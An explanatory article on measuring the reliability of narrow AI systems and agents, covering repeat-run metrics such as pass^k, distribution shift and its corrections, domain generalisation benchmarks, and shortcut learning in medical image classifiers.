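# Reliability of narrow AI systems under distribution shift, ambiguous instructions and missing context

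## What narrow AI systems are and how their reliability is measured

A narrow AI system uses a trained model to do one kind of work, such as reading X-rays, repairing software or answering an airline's customers. General-purpose assistants, by contrast, take whatever task a user brings. Engineers know in advance what a narrow system is for, so they can test it on that work. Many such systems score very well, but some of them fail in use when an input is unlike anything in the training data, a request has two reasonable readings, or a fact that the job depends on is missing.

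An AI system can be narrow by training or by deployment. A retinal-image classifier is narrow by training. Its developers collect photographs of the back of the eye, have specialists label each one for signs of disease, and fit a model to those pairs. The resulting model can only take in an image and output a label. A coding agent is narrow by deployment. It runs on a general language model that could also draft a letter, but the company deploying it has given it one role, with the tools and instructions for that role. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws a similar distinction between predictive models, which map inputs to labels, scores or forecasts, and tool-using agents, which retrieve information, call software and change things outside themselves. Most recent evidence about the software around a model concerns systems that are narrow by deployment,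 and it does not automatically apply to a classifier, which has no tools to misuse.

### Training, testing and the assumption between them

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the right ones. A large model can simply memorise its examples, so developers hold some back and measure accuracy on those. The held-out score is a fair forecast on one condition, that the cases in use come from the same source as the training examples. Statisticians call that source the training distribution. Cases drawn from it are in-distribution, cases from anywhere else are out-of-distribution, and a difference between training and use is a distribution shift. A clinic that buys a new camera may cause one without noticing. (Shifts come in several types, with different remedies.)

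The boundary is less clear for a general model in a narrow role, because its training text covers so much that nobody can say exactly what lies outside it. Such a model is usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a grader, which again assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows why this matters, using an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Its overall success rate is 35% if the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, but 65% if the easier one does. Running the same tasks more often cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

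### One turn of a coding agent

A language model alone only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's limited input; and controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions.

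Suppose a shop's export function writes British dates in the American order, and someone files a ticket about it. The harness gives the model the ticket, a list of tools and anything kept from earlier turns. The model then outputs its decision, a request to search the code for the date-formatting function. The request is only text, so the harness has to check that the command is allowed and run it in a sealed-off container. The harness then adds the search result, possibly shortened, to the model's input for the next turn. These steps repeat for opening the file, editing it and running the tests, until the model outputs a message that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

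A failure can start at any of these points. If the harness cuts the search result one line too early, the model never receives the fact it needs, and anyone who sees only the bad patch will blame the model. Here, "model" therefore means only the trained network, and "environment design" means every other choice about the system: the harness, tools, limits, checks and arrangements for handing work to people. The distinction matters in practice because *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) kept one model fixed and cut the run-to-run churn in its customer-feedback themes by 86–88% by changing the environment design.

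### The same accuracy, different reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right. Reliability is how dependably the system does its task under stated conditions, meaning whether it repeats its successes, withstands small changes, and fails in ways that people can foresee and contain. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability means little unless it defines failure, describes the operating conditions and includes documented evidence.

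Two agents can have the same expected score of 90% on a test that runs each task once, yet differ in how consistently they perform each task. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight on any one task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so repeating a task gives the same result every time. Most operators would prefer Agent B, because after a few weeks they can list the tasks it fails and send that work elsewhere.

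Two measures bring the difference out. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k,

and the benchmark figure is the average over tasks. With k = 8, Agent A has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%, while Agent B has 90% on both. Independence is a real assumption, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that coupling between runs often breaks it.

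Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

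When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight attempts. Newer models still show this gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
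|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The drop is steep, but Claude Opus 5, in the first row, still has a pass^20 of 47.5%. If it had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, as Agent A would, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. It therefore behaves much more like Agent B, with a large group of tasks it almost always completes. Qwen3.8-27B has a pass@20 of 89.4%, so it can do nearly all of the tasks at least occasionally, but it does few of them dependably.

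The right measure of reliability depends on what happens to a failed attempt. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 100 software tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 9. A team that can check patches well can sample several attempts and keep the best, so it would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that gets one attempt would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

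Average scores can completely hide instability between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that the share whose scores changed ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet.

 Rises and falls largely cancelled out, so the average over all tasks moved by 0.03 or less for every model.

Evaluators can also overstate their precision by treating repeated runs of the same task as independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for the grouping of runs into 20 tasks gives 0.073.

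### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a single run. If a job takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes can't be corrected, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that a typical run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a 33-step run would succeed 72% of the time and a 166-step run 19% of the time. For a 166-step run to succeed half the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.6%.

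Real agents do not follow this formula closely. Within each model, Vrdoljak and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of steps in a run and its score (correlations between −0.15 and +0.17). This is probably because many steps are checks, such as when the agent runs a test, reads the error and corrects the edit. Errors compound most when a mistake produces no error message or an action cannot be undone.

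### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeatability is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure the rest. It draws four dimensions of reliability from a survey of practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

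| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² per task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average divergence between runs in the types of action used |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
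| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
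| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.64 for a task that succeeds in nine runs out of ten. An early preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are not comparable with the final ones.

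The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended questions that require web browsing and file handling. The airline part of τ-bench was cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The researchers ran each task five times and set the control for random word choice to zero wherever the model allowed it.

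Accuracy climbed steadily over those two years, but reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.85, lower than that of an agent with 74.6% accuracy. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% have the same reliability score, 0.76.

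Some of that flatness comes from how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of it, and even the worst agent gets 0.84 on robustness, which leaves little room to improve. The individual metrics are better evidence. Calibration, which bears on when a system should hand work to a person, improved clearly in recent models, but the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures did not improve on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in varying order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

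### Rephrased instructions and broken tools

The most surprising result is that all 15 agents in the tracker were more robust to faults in tool calls than to paraphrased tasks. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Separately, they injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls. The ratio of accuracy under these conditions to original accuracy averaged 0.97 for faults and 0.86 for paraphrases.

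Tool faults were much rarer than new wording in these tests, so the results do not establish that models handle faults well and wording badly. Every task in the paraphrase test was reworded, while faults struck 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector also retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about one call in fifty ends in a failure that the model has to deal with, so much of the measured tolerance may come from the retry code. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the task, because the generator was told to preserve it but the protocol describes no separate check that it did.

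Sensitivity to wording still looks real, but it varies by task. Most leading models lost little accuracy on paraphrased τ-bench tasks, while several lost a lot on paraphrased GAIA tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline setting allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a slight misreading. In an open web search, the same misreading can change what the agent does from the first query onward. If they are right, part of a narrow system's robustness to wording comes from the limited range of things it can do.

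### What the overall score leaves out

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with only the Brier score used for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of this average because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. They compute it separately as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds.

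The score also doesn't measure usefulness. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it, and the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, above the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. The study also used only one harness per benchmark and excluded deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't give reliability in the classical engineering sense, the probability of running without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that nobody has yet defined the failures and operating conditions of such agents well enough to calculate that probability.

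The separate metrics are more useful than their average for a deployment decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts measures from Rabanser and colleagues but does not combine them, and it recommends setting minimum acceptable results before any testing begins.

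## How a change in the input data breaks a trained model

A distribution shift can make a held-out score a poor forecast, and a little probability is enough to show how. Let p be the training distribution and q the distribution the system meets in use. Both cover pairs of an input x, such as an image, and its correct label y, such as a diagnosis. The probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways:

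p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) is how common an input is, p(y | x) is how likely each label is given the input, p(y) is how common a label is, and p(x | y) is how likely each input is given the label. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors differs between p and q.

### Four kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
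| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y \| x) | A vehicle classifier trained mostly on daylight images goes to work at night |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is | p(x \| y) | A disease detector moves from a hospital to a screening programme, where the disease looks the same but is rarer |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x), the right label for a given input | Sometimes p(x) | A spam filter serves a new user who wants the newsletters that earlier users reported |
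| New classes | The set of possible labels | Often the look of the old classes | A classifier for cats and dogs receives a photo of a fox |

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), groups concept shift and new classes together as "semantic shift", but in practice they need different responses. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong, so somebody has to supply new ones. In the survey's example of a new class, a classifier for cats and dogs is shown a fox. It has no correct output however good its labels are, so the system needs some way to reject the image.

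Real changes often combine several types of shift. Tamang and colleagues mention models of electricity demand that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Hotter summers change p(x), because high temperatures become more common. Rooftop solar panels change p(y | x), because the same temperature now corresponds to a different grid demand. An engineer can spot the hotter summers from the inputs alone, but has to compare predictions with measured demand to detect the effect of the panels.

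### Why training controls error only where there are data

Let L(x) be a model's expected loss on input x, for instance its chance of being wrong. Training pushes down the average loss on the examples, which approximates

training error = Σ p(x) · L(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. If p(x) is zero for night images, their terms vanish whatever the model does with them. Two models could agree on every daylight image, disagree on every night image and have exactly the same training error. The chosen model will still output something at night, but no training example has tested that output.

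Under covariate shift there is a correction, provided the training data include at least some of every kind of input. Because p(y | x) stays the same, so does L(x), and multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

error in use = Σ q(x) · L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x).

The error in use is therefore the training error with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x). Suppose 90% of the training images show daylight and 10% show night, but the images in use are split equally between the two. Daylight images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and night images get a weight of 5. A model that is wrong on 2% of daylight images and 20% of night images has a training error of 3.8%, but the operator will see the weighted error of 11%. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that these weights can be estimated using only unlabeled inputs from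 the two settings.

If the training data contained no night images, the weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, because there would be no night examples to count more heavily. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the missing condition sufficient support. Consistently estimating the error in use requires either this condition or further assumptions.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable well before p(x) reaches zero. If half the images in use show night but only 10 of 10,000 training images do, each of those ten needs a weight of 500, and together they carry half of the total weight. One mislabelled image among them can then distort the result. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a single example can dominate in this way. Engineers can even out the weights by raising them to a power between 0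 and 1. With a power of one half, 500 becomes about 22. This makes the result more stable but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) tries to manage this trade-off by combining models.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that importance weights changed deep networks early in training, but that after enough training most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, and once all the losses are close to zero, weighting them has little effect. A smaller re-examination, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion. Weights remain useful for estimating a trained network's error from held-out examples, because the network has not fitted those.

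### A detector that gets worse without changing

Label shift can make a system's alarms unreliable even though the model works exactly as before. For example, a detector might flag 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clear 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Its developers test it on 1,000 hospital patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

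A screening programme then runs the same detector on 1,000 people, of whom 50 are ill. It flags 45 of the ill and 95 of the 950 healthy people. Only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are correct. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

This is also the easiest shift to correct, and the model doesn't need retraining. As *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains, the weight now depends only on the label. Illness gets 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and health gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Suppose the detector gives a patient a 90% probability of illness, which would be accurate at the hospital. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.1 and 0.1 by 1.9, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives a corrected probability of 32%.

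The programme can estimate how common the disease is from the share of people the detector flags. If a share r of people are ill, the detector flags 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) of everyone. It flagged 14%, so r is 5%. But this calculation assumes that p(x | y) stays the same. Screening tends to find disease earlier, when the signs are fainter, so sensitivity may well fall too, and the estimate would then be wrong.

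### The Ben-David bound and the term nobody can measure

The best-known general result on learning in one setting and predicting in another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain here is a setting with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one user's inbox. The source domain S supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain T is where the model will work. For every classifier h of a given type, with probability at least 1 − δ,

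ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the error in the target domain, which an operator wants to know. On the right, ε_S(h) is the error in the source domain, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

D measures how far apart the two domains are. Two classifiers of the given type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and D is twice the largest such difference for any pair, estimated from samples. D doesn't depend on labels, so engineers can approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The harder the inputs are to tell apart, the closer the domains are.

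Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, used a similar measure on motion recordings from phones. It ranges from 0 for indistinguishable domains to 1 for perfectly separable ones. Moving the phone to another part of the body, a change that a user would hardly think about, gave 0.91 with the same people and the same device. Switching to a dataset with other people and devices, but roughly the same phone position, gave a smaller shift of 0.78.

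The square-root term covers the uncertainty from using finite samples. It decreases with m, the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, and increases with v, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. For a linear classifier with about 1,000 features, 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 5.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless as a numerical guarantee here, although it still identifies what the target error depends on. Large neural networks are far more flexible than this classifier, which makes the term even larger for the same number of examples.

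The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of this type could achieve. Measuring it requires labels from the target domain, which the team lacks. Suppose newsletters make up 20% of all mail, and a new user wants them while everyone else reports them as spam. The new user's mail can be identical to everyone else's, so that D is zero, but a filter that looks only at the mail will misclassify each newsletter for one side or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. A team that deploys a model without target labels is assuming that the right answers follow the same rules in both domains. Someone who knows the work has to vouch for that assumption or check it by labeling a sample of the target data.

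### Accuracy on the line

Models with the same test score often perform similarly on other data, although the bound allows large differences. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They used a standard transformation called the probit to stretch both axes near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 models that classified small everyday photos and were tested on a newly collected set. It explained 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

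Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. This encouraged the view that developers could make a model robust just by improving its ordinary test score, since the most accurate model in the laboratory would also be the most accurate in the field. Miller and colleagues themselves left open whether this was the best way to improve performance under shift.

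Accuracy can fall a lot on shifted data even when it has a straight-line relationship with accuracy on familiar data. In one simulation, the line has a slope of 0.7 on the transformed axes. A model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would then get about 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 90% would get about 81.5%. The first model would still be more accurate, but its error rate would rise from 5% to about 12.5%.

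Some shifts produced no line at all. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. The theory that Miller and colleagues offer helps to explain the difference. In their simplified setting, a line appears when the direction of the shift is random with respect to what the models have learned. If the shift happens to hit the features that some models rely on and others ignore, there is no reason to expect one. (Shortcut features, a common cause of such differences, come next.)

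### One unfamiliar test set need not predict another

Accuracy on the line relates performance on one familiar dataset to performance on one unfamiliar dataset. A deployed system will meet many kinds of change, so it matters whether a model that handles one kind also handles others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2. The models had to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. The researchers trained each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others.

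Better models tend to score higher on every test, which would make almost any two test scores correlate. To remove that effect, the researchers recorded all the scores at many points during training and fitted a curve predicting the score on each unfamiliar test set from the score on the familiar one. They then checked whether a model that scored higher than predicted on one unfamiliar set also did so on another. They found no stable pattern, since deviations from the curve on the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. Larger models were no more consistent.

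The raw scores also show how far results can diverge. These two models both trained on SNLI, and guessing would score 50%:

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Anyone who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, which does no better than guessing on PAWS.

The study does not refute accuracy on the line, because it follows single models through training, while Miller and colleagues compared many finished ones. OPT also stayed near 50% on several test sets, where most changes in score are noise and would not correlate with anything. But the largest OLMo2 model scored above chance on all seven sets after training on SNLI, and the OLMo2 family showed no clear trend either. The experiments cover one task and fairly small models, but they are a good reason to test a narrow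 system separately on each kind of change its operators expect.

### Methods that aim to carry over better

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that are missing from the training data, so researchers have looked for ways to train models that transfer better. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled inputs from the target domain, while domain generalisation uses labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target.

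One family of methods looks for invariant features, which are the same across domains. Domain-adversarial training adds a second network that predicts which domain an input came from, and adjusts the features until those predictions fail. CORAL, a simpler method, matches the averages and covariances of the features. Both methods reduce the distance between domains, which seems like the right goal under the Ben-David bound, but they can also increase λ.

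Suppose the features of the detector described earlier are aligned so that they have the same distribution in the hospital and in the screening programme. Any classifier built on them then flags the same share of people in both. A classifier that is perfect at the hospital flags half of the people there, so it also flags half of those screened. Only 5% of those screened are ill, so at least 45% of them get a false alarm. This kind of alignment assumes that the mix of labels is about the same in both places. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds that it becomes unreliable when target inputs are scarce, or when irrelevant features such as the background are correlated with the label in the source data.

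Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. It assumes that a relation that holds in all the source domains will also hold in the next, but a handful of domains may be too few to tell a lasting relation from a coincidence.

Worst-group training, often called Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the second is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, whereas worst-group training selects the first. Kim and colleagues explain that the method typically assumes that developers know which group each example belongs to,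 and that the population in use is a new mixture of the same groups. If so, and if the error within each group stays the same, the error in use can't exceed that of the worst group. This limit doesn't apply to groups absent from training.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which pools all the source data. The comparison used 45,900 trained networks and seven image datasets, with one domain held out at a time. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. CORAL averaged 67.2% accuracy and worst-group training 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training.

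Part of the difficulty is choosing among candidate models without target labels. In one dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changed from domain to domain. When models were picked by their accuracy on source data, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they were picked by their accuracy on target data, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a much better model, but accuracy on the source data didn't show which one it was.

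Later work has mostly confirmed this. According to the review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, has since beaten the recent specialised methods on the same benchmark. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested one newer method in 384 runs. The method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points lower than ordinary training on four standard datasets, though these were too few to establish a difference.

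Specialised training methods can help, but how much depends heavily on the task. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks that combine video, sound and other signals. In diagnosing motor faults, the best specialised method reached 78.2%, against 69.9% for ordinary training. Networks trained directly on the target domain reached 99.9%, so the best specialised method recovered less than a third of the performance lost to the shift. The method that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with a gain of five points, came last on motor faults. The best gain in judging sentiment was about one point.

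Napoli and Borin ran 410,400 experiments on phone recordings and found that none of twelve alternative training objectives significantly beat the ordinary one on its own. Combining changes to the objective, the network's design and its starting point worked better, improving results by up to 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 points on new phone positions. These figures are probably optimistic for a real deployment, because the researchers picked the best of 260 combinations by its accuracy on the new data. Without that accuracy, even deciding when to stop training was hard, and deciding by source data captured 53% of the available gain on new datasets and 26% on new phone positions.

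Some evidence for domain adaptation is more encouraging. Kim and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the target inputs and in how far to trust each source, and they report large improvements over earlier methods when target inputs are very scarce. However, their tests use standard research datasets with known kinds of shift, and an operator rarely knows the kind of shift in advance. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) notes that the settings of an adaptation method often matter more than the choice of method, and that developers have no target labels to help them choose those settings.

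For a narrow system, labelling some cases from the target domain is often the better choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few cartoons. Even 200 randomly chosen target cases are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Labelled target cases can also be used for training, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight a small target sample against a large source sample. The more the two domains differ, the more weight the target cases should get.

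## Shortcuts, and why models with equal test scores fail differently

Some failures under distribution shift begin in training, when a model comes to depend on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

### How training selects a shortcut

Suppose a team trains a classifier on equal numbers of cow and camel images. The background matches the animal in 95% of the training images, with cows on grass and camels on sand, but in only 50% of the images in use. The animal's shape is harder to read but gives the right answer for 90% of images in both settings. A model that relies on the background scores 95% on the training images and on held-out images from the same source, so training and testing both favour it over a model that relies on shape, which scores 90%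 on each. In use, the shape model still scores 90%, while the background model scores 50%, no better than guessing.

Using both cues doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the most accurate policy on the training data is to follow the background whenever the two disagree, so the combined model's accuracy also falls from 95% to 50%. Even a shape cue that was right 97% of the time would not solve the problem. The training loss rewards well-calibrated probabilities, and for a camel on grass, the shape favours "camel" by 97 to 3 while the background favours "cow" by 95 to 5, which together make "camel" only 63% likely. Slightly blurring the animal could then change the answer to "cow".

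Networks also tend to learn easy features first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this "simplicity bias" as a preference for cues such as background textures, colour casts and watermarks over more complex features that matter to the task. Once a network can classify 95% of the images by their background, those images contribute little to the loss, so training on them does little to make the network learn other features. The remaining 5% could make it learn them, but a large network can memorise those images instead.

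Delzer and Bender produced this failure with tissue images from two hospitals, one set pinkish and the other more purple. They picked 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network trained on 800 of them classified every training image correctly and scored 99.0% on the remaining 200. On a balanced test it scored 55.3%, and only 9.2% on its worst combination of hospital and diagnosis. Only four of the 200 held-out images broke the link between colour and diagnosis. The network got two of those four wrong and made no other errors on the held-out set, a result few teams would worry about.

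Scoring the exceptions separately would have exposed the shortcut, but somebody has to suspect the colour first.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A 2020 article by Robert Geirhos and colleagues did much to popularize the term "shortcut learning". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their point: many possible models do well on familiar data, but only some of them solve the problem as intended.

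In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether pneumonia detectors still work on X-rays from other hospital systems. According to Delzer and Bender, a detector relied on marks in the images that were specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

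Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of patients at one and 5% at the other have pneumonia. A model that reads only the hospital's mark gives every patient at the first hospital one score and every patient at the second a lower one. Its performance can be measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC is 0.72 on the pooled data but exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, within either hospital.

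Other shortcuts come from doctors' own work. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a detector of collapsed lungs that used chest tubes as a cue. Doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis, so the patients who most need the detector don't have one yet.

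### Equal test scores, different models

In the cow and camel example, the model learned the shortcut because it scored better. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, which any two well-trained models should share. They were more interested in cases where two features predict equally well. If shape and background were equally accurate on the training data, an arbitrary detail of training could decide which one the model used. This is pipeline underspecification, in which one training procedure can yield many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. Some researchers also call unclear user requests underspecified, but that is an unrelated problem.

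Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 per day both with β = 1.3 and D = 1 day and with β = 0.4 and D = 10 days. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infected in the first and about 40% in the second.

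D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, varying only the last stage of training. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. Some used ImageNet photos with severe artificial corruption, and one used ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

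| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

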